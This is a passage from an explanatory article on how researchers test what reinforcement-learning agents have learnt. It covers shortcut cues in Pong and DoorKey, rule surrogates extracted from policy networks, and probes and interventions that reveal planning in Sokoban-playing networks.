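Working with objects and relations may not be enough for an agent to avoid the problem. The DoorKey trees that could use relations kept their scores on every grid size, but according to TU Darmstadt's summary, agents built on lists of objects also did badly on the simplified Atari games.

The Pong tree is short enough to follow by eye, and its conditions are relations between objects, but it keeps the paddle level with the opponent instead of the ball. Stating rules in terms of objects excludes some bad rules, such as those about particular pixels, but "level with the opponent" is as easy to state as "level with the ball".

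Readable rules also let a person find a mistake and correct it. The Pong researchers needed only one small change to remove the opponent from the inputs. Agents they rewarded for staying close to the ball did not rely on the opponent either. Both fixes required someone to know in advance which object should matter.

The object-based agents also help with the objection about unfamiliar images, because they receive positions instead of pixels, so a strange-looking screen cannot cause their failures. When such an agent fails against a lazy opponent, its input contains only familiar kinds of values in a new combination, which makes a wrong rule the likelier explanation. The argument does not fully apply to alterations that remove an object, because the distance to a missing object has no sensible value, and a decision tree will still act on whatever number it receives.

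### Do the agents lack meaningful policies?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts, and that testing agents in the environment they trained in is not enough to establish human-like intelligence. Their evidence supports the second conclusion well, since ordinary Pong scores could not distinguish the agents that needed the opponent's paddle from the one that did not. They also claim that the agents fail to learn meaningful policies, which goes further than the evidence.

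A policy that wins at Pong by following the opponent is meaningful in ordinary Pong. Its condition covers positions the agent has never met, and it exploits a real regularity, because the opponent's program follows the ball. But its scope is too narrow for a game in which the opponent stops. The training game never included such an opponent, so whether the altered game counts as "the same task" depends on the tester's idea of Pong, which the agent had no access to.

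A drop in score also shows less about a policy than a test of a specific cue does. For Pong, the researchers had a specific rival rule, a reason why it worked, two alterations that targeted it and a repaired agent. For most of the other games, they had only the drop, which may come from a shortcut, from a network that no longer recognises familiar objects in a slightly different picture, or from a narrow rule of the right kind, such as one that works only in traffic. The drop alone doesn't establish that an agent learned a shortcut.

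The defense of the agents also has limits. If a small, harmless change to the picture halves an agent's score, then the network's representation of the condition depends on details that a general rule would ignore. The network then fails the second of the three conditions for applying the intended rule, because no pattern in its activations corresponds to the condition across the whole range. The unfamiliarity of the changed picture would explain why the agent failed, but it would not show that the agent had the intended rule all along. One could claim only that the agent had the rule over a narrower range.

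The results probably show that the agents have learnt policies that work within the regularities of one game, that at least some of these policies use cues nobody intended, and that the size of a drop in performance alone is not enough to tell which. The study is a preprint.

### Designing a change that separates two rules

To design a useful alteration, the tester writes down two specific rules, looks for a situation in which they lead to different actions, and changes as little else as possible. In DoorKey, the rival rules for the second room are "go to the green square" and "go to the bottom-right corner".

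Suppose the grid has six rows and six columns inside its outer walls, with the dividing wall in the third column and the door in the third row. The agent stands in the open doorway and faces the far wall. The bottom-right corner is three cells ahead and three to the right. The tester moves the green square to the top-right corner, which is three cells ahead and two to the left. Both corners are in the agent's view and about equally far away. An agent that has learned to go to the green square should turn left, and one that has learned to go to the bottom-right corner should turn right.

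Moving the square only a short way up the right-hand wall would be a poor test, because an agent heading down that wall to the usual corner would step on the square by accident and collect the reward, like the CoinRun agent that bumps into a coin.

The tester should count separately how often the agent goes to the square, goes to the empty corner, or does neither, because the success rate counts the last two as failures. Walking purposefully to the empty corner is evidence for the habit. Wandering about or walking into a wall supports neither rule and suggests that the new arrangement confused the agent.

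A control helps to interpret the third result. The tester leaves the green square in its usual corner and puts a blue ball in the top-right corner. Both rules now lead to the usual corner, and the only change is the ball. If the agent still reaches the goal, an unfamiliar object in the top-right corner is not enough to make it fail. If it doesn't, the tester cannot conclude much from the test with the moved square.

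The test also needs different layouts. A network that always picks its most probable action will behave identically each time it runs in the same layout, so ten runs there provide no more evidence than one. In ten layouts with different walls and doors, an agent that chose between the corners by coin toss would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the green square every time.

Other parts of the rule set need other alterations:

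| Alteration | Intended rule | Rival rule | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green square in the top-right corner | Go to the green square | Go to the bottom-right corner | Which corner the agent reaches first |
| Door open from the start | Go straight through the doorway | Always fetch the key first | Whether the agent picks up the key |
| A ball in the first room as well as the key | Go to the key | Go to the only loose object in the room | Which object the agent approaches |

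The open door is a simplification of the kind that Blüml and colleagues used, and it shows how an agent can score well with the wrong rule. An agent that always fetches the key still reaches the goal, only later. If the detour takes 12 steps and the step limit is 400, the reward falls by 0.9 × 12 ÷ 400, or about 0.03, so the agent would appear to pass on a chart of scores. A tester who watches the agent sees that it fetches the key whether or not the door is locked.

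An agent may also have learnt both rules. Suppose it goes to the green square in seven layouts and to the old corner in three. Moving the square puts the two cues in conflict, so the result measures which one has more weight. An agent that prefers the corner might still be able to use the square. To find out, the tester has to remove the habitual cue, as the Pong researchers did when they hid the opponent. In DoorKey, one could replace the second room with a much larger one, so that the old corner becomes a patch of floor in the middle, and put the square at different distances and in different directions from the door. An agent that finds the square there can use it as a cue, even if it prefers the corner when both are present.

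## Rule sets extracted from a trained policy

Researchers can use an altered game to separate two rules only if they have already thought of both. In Pong, they noticed that an agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the agent chose its actions with a decision tree they could read. They can't read a policy network this way, but they can fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to its behaviour. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network.

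A surrogate for the DoorKey agent can have as few as eight or nine rules and play about as well as the network. Whether this means the network has learnt those rules depends on how the rules were produced.

### From a network to a list of rules

To extract rules, a researcher fixes the weights of a trained network, lets it play, and records each state with the action the network ranks highest there. In DoorKey, one pair might be the state "no key in hand, key straight ahead" and the action "pick up". A standard learning algorithm then fits a decision tree or a list of rules to the pairs.

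A surrogate fitted once to a network's play often plays badly even when its fidelity is high. After one small mistake, it reaches a state the network would not have reached, has no examples to follow there, and makes a bigger mistake. Garrido-Merchán observed this on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The network scored 221, while surrogates fitted once to its play scored between −467 and −240 and almost never landed. Their agreement with the network on held-out states still rose as he allowed them to make finer distinctions.

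The remedy is to let the surrogate play, record the action the network would take in each state the surrogate reaches, add these state-action pairs to the data and fit the surrogate again. This method, known as DAgger, dates from 2011. Trained this way, the LunarLander surrogates scored −201 with the coarsest distinctions and 155 with the finest.

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, uses the same loop to extract decision trees and gives each state a weight:

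$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the value of the state, and the second term is the value of the worst action available there. The weight is therefore the most that a single mistake in that state could cost, and VIPER trains the tree mainly on states where it is large. A wasted turn in an empty DoorKey room costs a step or two, so that state counts for little. (Garrido-Merchán's PPO networks do not estimate action values. For his VIPER trees he used the gap between the network's scores for its two favourite actions instead.)

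Both methods need a network that the researcher can keep querying. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) instead work from a fixed set of recorded decisions. They fit a linear policy, which chooses actions by adding up weighted features, and focus it on decisions with a high advantage. Their example is financial trading, where buying or not buying usually makes little difference and a few large price movements determine the profit.

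Weighting decisions by how much reward a mistake would lose makes sense if the surrogate will be used in place of the network. It has a drawback for understanding how the network works, because a revealing habit can have little effect on reward. An agent that fetches the key even when the door is already open loses very little reward, and a surrogate fitted mostly to decisions where mistakes lose a lot could easily miss this habit.

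### A program for the key and the door

Garrido-Merchán's surrogates are Prolog programs, which consist of logical rules. He developed the method on KeyDoor, a small grid he designed. Its left room has three columns, its right room has two, and both have four rows. The agent moves in four directions without having to turn, picks up the key by standing on it, receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every step.

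An agent in KeyDoor can reach 16,944 states. Garrido-Merchán recorded the network's preferred action in every one of them, which he calls a census, so the surrogate's fidelity is exact rather than estimated from a sample.

An algorithm then builds the rules one at a time. It takes an action, such as "pick up", and looks for a condition that covers many of the states in which the network picks up and few others. A "pick up" rule with no condition covers all the right states but is wrong in almost all others. Adding "the agent is on the key" removes most of the errors. The algorithm can add up to three conditions from a fixed vocabulary, and it gives more weight to states the network visits often. After finishing a rule, it removes the states that rule covers and repeats the search on the rest. The last rule has no condition, so the program always produces an action.

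A typical rule looks like this:

`act(S, move(D)) :- dir_to(S, key, D), !.`

The sign `:-` means "if", and capital letters are variables. In state S, the agent moves in direction D if D leads to the key. Because D can stand for any of the four directions, one rule covers all four. The exclamation mark stops the search as soon as a rule has fired, so when several rules fit, the agent follows the first one in the list.

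In the last stage, the algorithm tries adding a rule, removing one or changing the order. It keeps a change only if the program's exact return rises by at least a set margin. The return has an upper limit, so the editing must eventually stop.

Editing made no difference to the programs extracted from networks that Garrido-Merchán had trained until they solved the task. These programs had six rules and already earned the best possible return, 0.8122, slightly more than the networks did. He stopped other training runs early, at about 300,000 steps, and the programs from these weaker networks averaged only 0.60. After at most two edits, fourteen of these fifteen programs reached the best possible return, and the other came within 0.002 of it.

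The main practical benefit of readable rules is that one can find and repair their faults, as these edited programs show. In three of the weaker programs, the rule for walking to the key had an extra condition about being next to the door, so an agent standing beside the door without the key got stuck. Garrido-Merchán gave the three programs to a language model, Claude, which identified the fault and proposed four edits. All four edits raised the return, and all three programs reached the optimum.

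But a repaired program is worse evidence about the network. After editing, the programs agreed with the weaker networks in only about 71% of the states that came up in play, because the procedure had optimised the programs for return and so removed the networks' mistakes.

### The rules for DoorKey

Garrido-Merchán also applied the method to DoorKey. One of the fifteen programs he extracted there contains eight rules, which in plain English are:

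1. If there is a path to the goal, take the next step along it.
2. If the key is straight ahead, pick it up.
3. If the door is straight ahead and the agent has the key, toggle.
4. If the door is straight ahead, toggle.
5. If there is a path to the key, take the next step along it.
6. If there is a path to the door, take the next step along it.
7. If the cell ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, toggle.

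At first sight, this is the strategy a person would write down. The goal comes first because no path to it exists until the door is open. Until then, the program falls through to the key and the door.

Deleting the rule that mentions both the door and the key would not change any action, because an agent facing the door with the key would still toggle under the rule that mentions only the door. The program's action at the door therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent has the key. An agent facing the locked door without the key would toggle repeatedly, without effect, until time ran out.

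The odd rule could be a by-product of the fitting, or it could reflect the network's own behaviour, since the algorithm adds rules to explain states that earlier rules don't cover. Here those are the states in which the agent faces the door without the key. If the network does tend to toggle there, it has not learnt "with the key, open the door" as cleanly as its score suggests. Recording the network's actions in those states would show which explanation is right, which reading the program cannot do.

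### What a disagreement can cost

High fidelity does not guarantee a similar return, as LunarLander showed. Garrido-Merchán proves a limit on how much return the surrogate can lose:

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S) \le \frac{2\,R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here π_T is the network's policy when it always takes its most probable action, π_S is the surrogate, and J is a policy's expected discounted return. R_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and γ is the discount factor. The disagreement rate ε is the share of states in which the two policies choose different actions, with each state weighted by the share of discounted time the network spends there.

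With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 200. Rewards between −1 and 1 give returns between −100 and 100 at this discount factor, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200. The formula therefore gives no useful guarantee for a surrogate that agrees with the network 99% of the time. For a guaranteed gap of at most 1, the surrogate and the network could disagree in only one state out of 20,000.

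The formula is so loose because it is based on the worst case for every disagreement. At γ = 0.99 the discounted steps add up to 100, so a disagreement rate of 0.01 amounts to one disagreement per run, and that one disagreement is treated as turning the best possible outcome into the worst. Most disagreements matter far less. For example, if the key is two cells ahead and two to the left, it makes no difference which way the agent goes first.

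Garrido-Merchán's sharper version replaces the worst case with the actual cost:

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\, A^{\pi_S}(s, a_T(s))$$

D is the set of states in which the network and the surrogate disagree, d(s) is the share of discounted time that the network spends in state s, and a_T(s) is the network's action there. The advantage A^{π_S} is how much better it is to take the network's action once and then follow the surrogate than to follow the surrogate throughout. States in which the two agree add nothing to the sum, because a deterministic policy has no advantage over itself. Counting every term as a loss, even if it is a gain, turns the sum into an upper limit on the gap in either direction, which Garrido-Merchán calls a certificate.

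Suppose again that the two disagree in 1% of states, and that each disagreement lowers the return by about 0.02, roughly two wasted steps. The limit is then 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02 instead of 200. In KeyDoor, the fully trained networks and their programs disagreed in 5% of states. The first formula allows a gap of about 990, while the certificate gives 0.073. The true gap was also 0.073, with the program ahead, because its action was at least as good wherever the two disagreed. The certificate was less exact for unedited programs from the weaker networks, giving 0.74 when the true gap was 0.37.

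These figures make the certificate look more useful than it is. Computing it requires the complete rules of the environment and the surrogate's value in every state. Anyone who has these can calculate both returns directly and subtract one from the other. The certificate adds only a breakdown of where the loss arises. It also doesn't show how the network chooses its actions, because it compares actions and their consequences and would be the same for any network with the same action preferences.

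### Transfer to other grids

For DoorKey, Garrido-Merchán extracted his programs on the 8 × 8 grid and then ran them on smaller and larger ones. The table adds the programs to the comparison of networks and trees described earlier, with typical returns over fifteen training runs:

| | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (used for extraction) | 16 × 16 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 weights |
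| Prolog program | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| Tree with relations | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER tree with relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| Tree with cell coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER tree with cell coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

(A leaf is an end point of a tree, where it gives an action.)

The nine rules transfer to the 16 × 16 grid, but so does the network they were extracted from, so their success there adds no evidence about what the network learnt. The trees over cell coordinates fail where the same networks succeed, so a surrogate can fail entirely because of the terms the researcher chose for describing the world.

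Fidelity is a poor guide to transfer here. The Prolog programs matched the networks in 90.7% of held-out states on the 8 × 8 grid, against about 98.7% for the trees with relations, yet they transferred equally well. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless choices between equally short paths, but with so many of them, the programs describe the networks only approximately at best.

### Tasks where rules fit badly

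In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, based on four numbers that include the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. There are no objects to relate to one another, and conditions in the extracted program can only compare one number with a threshold. A program with nine rules matched the network in about 90% of states but scored only about 210, against the network's 490, because small errors add up over a long run of balancing. About 34 rules were enough to score 473. Decision trees beat Garrido-Merchán's programs in all fifteen training runs, by an average of 76 to 79 points.

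Threshold rules have difficulty matching a network partly because they can only divide a chart with horizontal and vertical lines. Suppose the network pushes right whenever the angle plus half the turning speed is positive. On a chart of angle against speed, the border between "left" and "right" is a slanted line, which the rules have to approximate with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that cutting each of d numbers into B intervals reduces disagreement with the network in proportion to 1/B, while the number of boxes along such a border grows as B^(d−1). Halving the error can therefore take eight times as many boxes in CartPole, which has four numbers, and 128 times as many in LunarLander, which has eight. This is a worst case, and his algorithm needed fewer rules in practice, but its LunarLander programs still grew from about 20 rules to about 300 without matching the network.

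If the vocabulary included the sum "angle plus half the turning speed", one rule would be enough. So a long list of rules can mean either that the network's behaviour has no simple description, or that its simple description needs terms the researcher did not supply.

Extraction can also go badly when the features describe objects. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, trained networks on relations between objects in Atari games and converted the networks into if-then rules that vote on the action. In Pong, a network with a shortened list of relations scored 19.0, and its rules scored 15.0. Another network, with the full list and one layer fewer, scored 17.0, but its rules scored −15.8, not far above random play. Each score is an average over only five games. The two networks played about equally well, though, so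 the collapse in the second case is stronger evidence about the conversion than about which network had learnt something like rules.

### Mining a few rules and enforcing them

A surrogate that has to cover every state will contain some rules that fit poorly. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, look only for rules that fit well and ignore the rest of the policy. They recorded 600 episodes of each trained agent and searched for two types of rule. A positive rule gives an action the agent takes in certain situations, and a negative rule gives an action it avoids, defined as the one with the lowest Q-value. They kept only rules that were right at least 90% of the time and applied in at least 1% of situations.

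In PAC-Man, a game in which the agent eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, one extracted rule was "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". Tappler and colleagues then added domain knowledge. Because a maze works the same way in every direction, the rule should also hold for east, south and west. In driving simulations, a rule for moving to the left lane should also hold, mirrored, for the right lane, and a rule about one nearby car should hold for the others.

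They then made the agent obey the generalised rules while it played. If the positive rules that fit the situation agree on a single action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value among those the negative rules don't block. If the agent earns significantly more reward with the rules than without them, it must sometimes have departed from them and earned less as a result, which the authors call a weakness in the policy.

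Tappler and colleagues tested six PAC-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five training runs for each. Between 5% and 16% of the generalised rule sets revealed a weakness in the policy. Randomly generated rules did worse in eight environments and better in three of the driving tasks. The lower percentages should be read with some caution, because the researchers tried up to about 120 rule sets on a policy, and a few useless ones would pass their significance test by chance.

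They also combined the rule sets that helped and compared the result with simply training the agent for twice as long. The average reward rose in all eleven environments. Five of them show the range:

| Environment | Original agent | With combined rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small level | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| PAC-Man, original level | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Highway, fast version | 48 | 194 | 74 |
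| Roundabout | 361 | 777 | 499 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

This is better evidence about the policies themselves than a surrogate's fidelity is. In the small PAC-Man level, agents avoided a wall to the north when there was no pellet that way, and enforcing the same rule in the other directions raised their score, so they evidently did not avoid pointless moves equally well in every direction. In the original level, Tappler and colleagues mined versions of the rule for other directions that applied only under several extra conditions. This behaviour looks more like separate heuristics for directions such as north and east than like one rule about walls. The input may have encouraged this, because it represents walls in each direction as separate numbers, and nothing in an ordinary network makes it treat those numbers alike.

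The inference is weaker for driving. If random rules can raise a score, an improvement does not necessarily mean that the agent lacked the particular rule. Blocking some actions may simply have slowed down a reckless driver.

### Imitating a network and describing it

Extraction uses only the network's choices. If the KeyDoor network were replaced with a table of its action probabilities for each of the 16,944 states, the census would yield the same pairs and the algorithm would build the same six rules. Because such a table conforms to the rules without applying any, the extracted program is not evidence that the network applies rules.

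Surrogates are still useful. A short, faithful surrogate shows that a network's behaviour is regular and describes the regularity in a testable form. If the behaviour were a jumble of unrelated responses, no list of nine rules would match it in 90% of states. But some of this regularity comes from the task. The best way to play DoorKey has a short description, so any agent that plays it well, for whatever reason, will have a fairly short surrogate.

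Several rule sets can also fit the same behaviour. In DoorKey, the agent has the key exactly when no key lies on the floor, as long as it never puts the key down. One program could send the agent to the door when it has the key, and another when it sees no key on the floor. Both would have the same fidelity in every ordinary layout, and the algorithm would choose between them based on some detail of its scoring. A tester could find out which program fits the network by placing two keys in the first room. After picking up one of them, an agent that relies on whether it has a key should head for the door, and an agent that relies on whether it sees a key on the floor should head for the other key.

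The vocabulary of predicates (conditions a rule can test) matters even more than the choice among programs. Garrido-Merchán fixed it by hand and acknowledges that his method cannot invent new ones. The eight DoorKey rules look simple because the condition "there is a path to the goal" requires a search through the grid that accounts for walls and the locked door. In KeyDoor, the rules and the code that tests their conditions total 133 lines. A network that sees only a 7 × 7 block and has no memory could not do this search when the route runs outside its view. It might produce the same steps with a few local responses, and the extracted rule would still refer to a path.

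Extracted rules can mislead, as the DoorKey agent with the corner habit shows. In the layouts it trained on, its steps in the second room follow the shortest path to the goal. The algorithm will therefore write "if there is a path to the goal, take the next step along it", because its vocabulary contains goals but no corners. The resulting program matches the agent's actions in every ordinary layout but is wrong about what the agent responds to. If corners were added to the vocabulary, a corner rule and a goal rule would fit equally well, which would reveal the ambiguity but not which rule the agent uses.

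Better fidelity on ordinary layouts cannot close this gap, but testing on altered layouts, such as the room with two keys, can narrow it. Tests of whether the surrogate predicts the network's mistakes are particularly informative. Many mechanisms lead to the correct action, but few would lead an agent to toggle a locked door without the key, so a program that correctly predicted this mistake would be somewhat more credible.

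Even this evidence concerns behaviour. Showing that the network applies an extracted rule still requires intervening on its activations. If a surrogate contains the rule "with the key, go to the door", then changing the network's internal record from holding the key to not holding it should send the agent back towards the key. The surrogate helps by identifying which condition to look for and what should happen when it changes.

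### Agents built from rules

Some researchers avoid the gap by training rules in the first place. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, object that explanations produced after training are detached from the actual decision process. Their agent has no neural network. It estimates the value of each action by adding up weighted rules:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s)$$

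Each φ is a condition that equals 1 if it holds in state s and 0 otherwise, and β is the number of points the rule adds to action a. The agent takes the action with the highest total. During training, the algorithm repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, recalculates the remaining weights and adds the new rule that most improves the estimates. Yang and colleagues report that these agents matched or beat standard deep methods, including PPO, in seven classic environments.

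This agent clearly applies rules, since it evaluates their conditions to produce an action, but it uses them less like the DoorKey program does than one might expect. Suppose "pick up" gets 0.35 if the key is straight ahead, while "move forward" gets 0.20 if the agent has no key and 0.10 if the door is out of view. If all three conditions hold, the agent picks up the key, because 0.35 exceeds the total of 0.30 for "move forward". The agent adds the weights instead of ranking the rules, so one more small rule in favour of moving forward could reverse the result. By the definitions used here, this is a readable bundle of heuristics.

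Studying a rule-based agent does not show what a neural network has learnt, because they are different agents. A rule-based agent's training searches among rules and can only produce rules, whereas a network's training adjusts weights and may or may not produce them. Replacing a trained network with a rule set extracted from it, as in the Pong experiments of Grandien and colleagues, also creates a different agent. The new agent applies the rules, but this does not show whether the original network did. A good score for either kind of agent shows that rules of a certain form are sufficient for the task.

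Rule-based agents could help test extraction methods. A researcher could hide such an agent's rules and extract a surrogate rule set from its behaviour. If the surrogate matched nearly all the agent's actions but its rules differed from the real ones, that would show how far to trust the same method on a network whose rules, if it has any, are unknown.

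## Rules inside the network

Extracted rules describe an agent's behaviour. To find out whether the network applies a rule such as "if you don't have the key, go to it", researchers use a probe to look for the rule's condition in the network and an intervention to test the rule's effect.

### Testing for one condition

The simplest probe is linear. It gives each possible answer a score by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results:

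$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here g is the list of activations, w_k is the list of weights for answer k, and the probe gives the answer with the highest score. To train a probe on DoorKey, a researcher records the activations at thousands of steps, labels each step "has the key" or "has no key", and adjusts the probe's weights until its answers match the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on steps from other episodes.

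A high probe score can be weak evidence about the network. In DoorKey, the observation shows a carried key, so a probe on the raw observation would also be right every time. Researchers therefore train such a probe for comparison. The comparison is more useful for conditions that the input does not show directly. For example, an agent with memory may have turned its back on the key. If a probe can read the key's direction from the activations but a probe on the current view cannot, the network must have stored that direction.

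Even if a probe predicts a condition better from the network's activations than from the raw input, the network may represent that condition without using it. The probe may also have detected a different condition that coincided with the intended one in the data, such as "no key lies on the floor". A large probe can compute an answer that the network itself never computes, so researchers often keep probes small.

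Only an intervention shows whether the network uses a rule's condition, such as whether the agent has a key. For example, an agent might hold a key, with a second key on the floor to its left and the locked door to its right. If it follows the rules "without the key, go to the key" and "with the key, go to the door", it should turn right. If a researcher then shifts the activations towards "has no key" without changing the observation, it should turn left.

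One way to make the shift is to add the probe's own weights to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding w_k, the weight vector for answer k, to the activations raises the score for k by |w_k|², the sum of the squared weights. Adding a random vector of the same length disturbs the network just as much, but with 32 activations, it typically changes that score by only about 18% (1/√32) as much. Random vectors are therefore a useful control. If they turn the agent left as often as w_k does, w_k may be causing the turns just by disrupting the network.

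### Objects in CoinRun and concepts in chess

Early work of this kind mostly looked for features that a rule could use and did not test whole rules. In a detailed analysis of one CoinRun agent, researchers found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in a middle layer of its network. When they edited the weights by hand to blind the network to buzzsaws, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% over 10,000 levels, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. The buzzsaw feature therefore helped to produce the jumps that avoid buzzsaws. The network also had other ways of detecting them, because the unedited agent lost far more levels, 32.2%, to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible in the game.

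Finding a feature that detects an object does not show what rule the agent follows for that object. The CoinRun network recognised coins, and its estimate of success briefly rose when it mistook a shape in the background for one. But an agent that recognises coins could still head for the end of the level, as other CoinRun agents did when a tester moved the coin.

Another early study, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, searched the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human players use. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) write in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that linear probes have given valuable insights into such networks, but they warn that explanations of trained networks can be illusory and often have little predictive power. Probing alone could show that a chess network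 represents a concept, but not which moves the concept leads to.

### A puzzle that punishes careless moves

Researchers have gone further with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner can no longer be moved. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and the player may not find out until much later. The reward is 1 for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step.

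In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays this game well. Its memory consists of several layers. Each layer is a grid with the same layout as the board and holds 32 activations per square. The network updates a square's activations from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using 3 × 3 blocks of weights called kernels. It applies the same kernels at every square. The most closely studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, and each pass is called a tick. The memory carries over from one action to the next.

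The DRC has no built-in simulator of Sokoban or search procedure, so any planning it does must have come from training. MuZero, by contrast, searches through possible moves using a learned model of its environment.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC for 250 million steps. It then solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. On harder levels, it did better when they made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave the network extra ticks of computation. This looks like planning, but they wanted evidence from inside the network.

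### Reading future moves from single squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning on a grid might store its plan square by square, so they defined two concepts for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again during the level and, if so, in which direction it will move when it next does. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode ended.

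The researchers' smallest probes read the 32 activations at one square and choose among five answers, so they have 160 weights. Larger probes read a 3 × 3 block of squares and have 1,440 weights. The researchers trained both kinds on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They did the same with probes that read the raw board.

Simply counting correct answers would have been misleading. The agent never returns to roughly four in five squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 80% of the time. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of squares labelled "up" that really are "up") with recall R (the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds):

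$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They calculated it for each answer separately and then averaged the five. The probe that always answered "never" would get about 0.18. The table gives averages for the second layer, worked out from the scores they report for each answer:

| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
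| 3 × 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the network's memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A wider view doubles the score when the input is the raw board but barely improves it when the input is the network's memory. The network evidently stores what will happen on a square in the activations for that square.

The raw board is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a linear probe that sees one square or nine cannot work out a route. The effect of training on the scores matters more. Bush and colleagues probed copies of the network saved after every million steps, and the scores rose mostly near the start of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from standing still only once the two concepts were well formed.

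They also tested a rival idea, that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". They used probes that read a whole layer, with 10,240 weights, to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent does not seem to store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

### Steering the agent

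To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where it can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares of the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

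| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same norm as the probe's weights. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's path in layer 3, so some of them must have sent the agent the long way often. The probe's weights still worked much better, except for box routes in layer 1, where the gap was smaller.

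In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues' interventions improved the agent's play, which accidental damage is unlikely to do. They built levels where a corridor contains a box and has a target at its far end. The corridor's entrance is also a target, and another box is beside it. The obvious move is to push that nearby box onto the entrance, which earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these 200 levels when it acted immediately, but solved most of them if it first stood still for a few steps. Adding the representation of "the agent will step into the corridor" at the entrance let it solve levels without waiting. This worked well in the second layer, where adding the correct push direction for the nearby box did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the push direction worked much better than the step into the corridor.

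The agent therefore depends on what it stores about future moves. These experiments do not show how it comes to store this information, or whether a general rule produces it.

### Channels that hold a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of another DRC, which has three layers and three ticks and was trained for two billion steps. Each layer has 32 channels. A channel has one activation for each square, so it can be drawn as a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and could label 75 of them.

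Many channels have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right when it is there. Twenty channels hold such paths for boxes, ten hold the agent's own path, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 channels the path channels. Most of the others mark targets, extract the next action or have no clear meaning.

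Some path channels cover the next ten or so steps, and others cover moves further ahead. This separation is useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first one, and then the activation passes to the short-term channel.

To check that the path channels carry the plan, the researchers erased the values that certain channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

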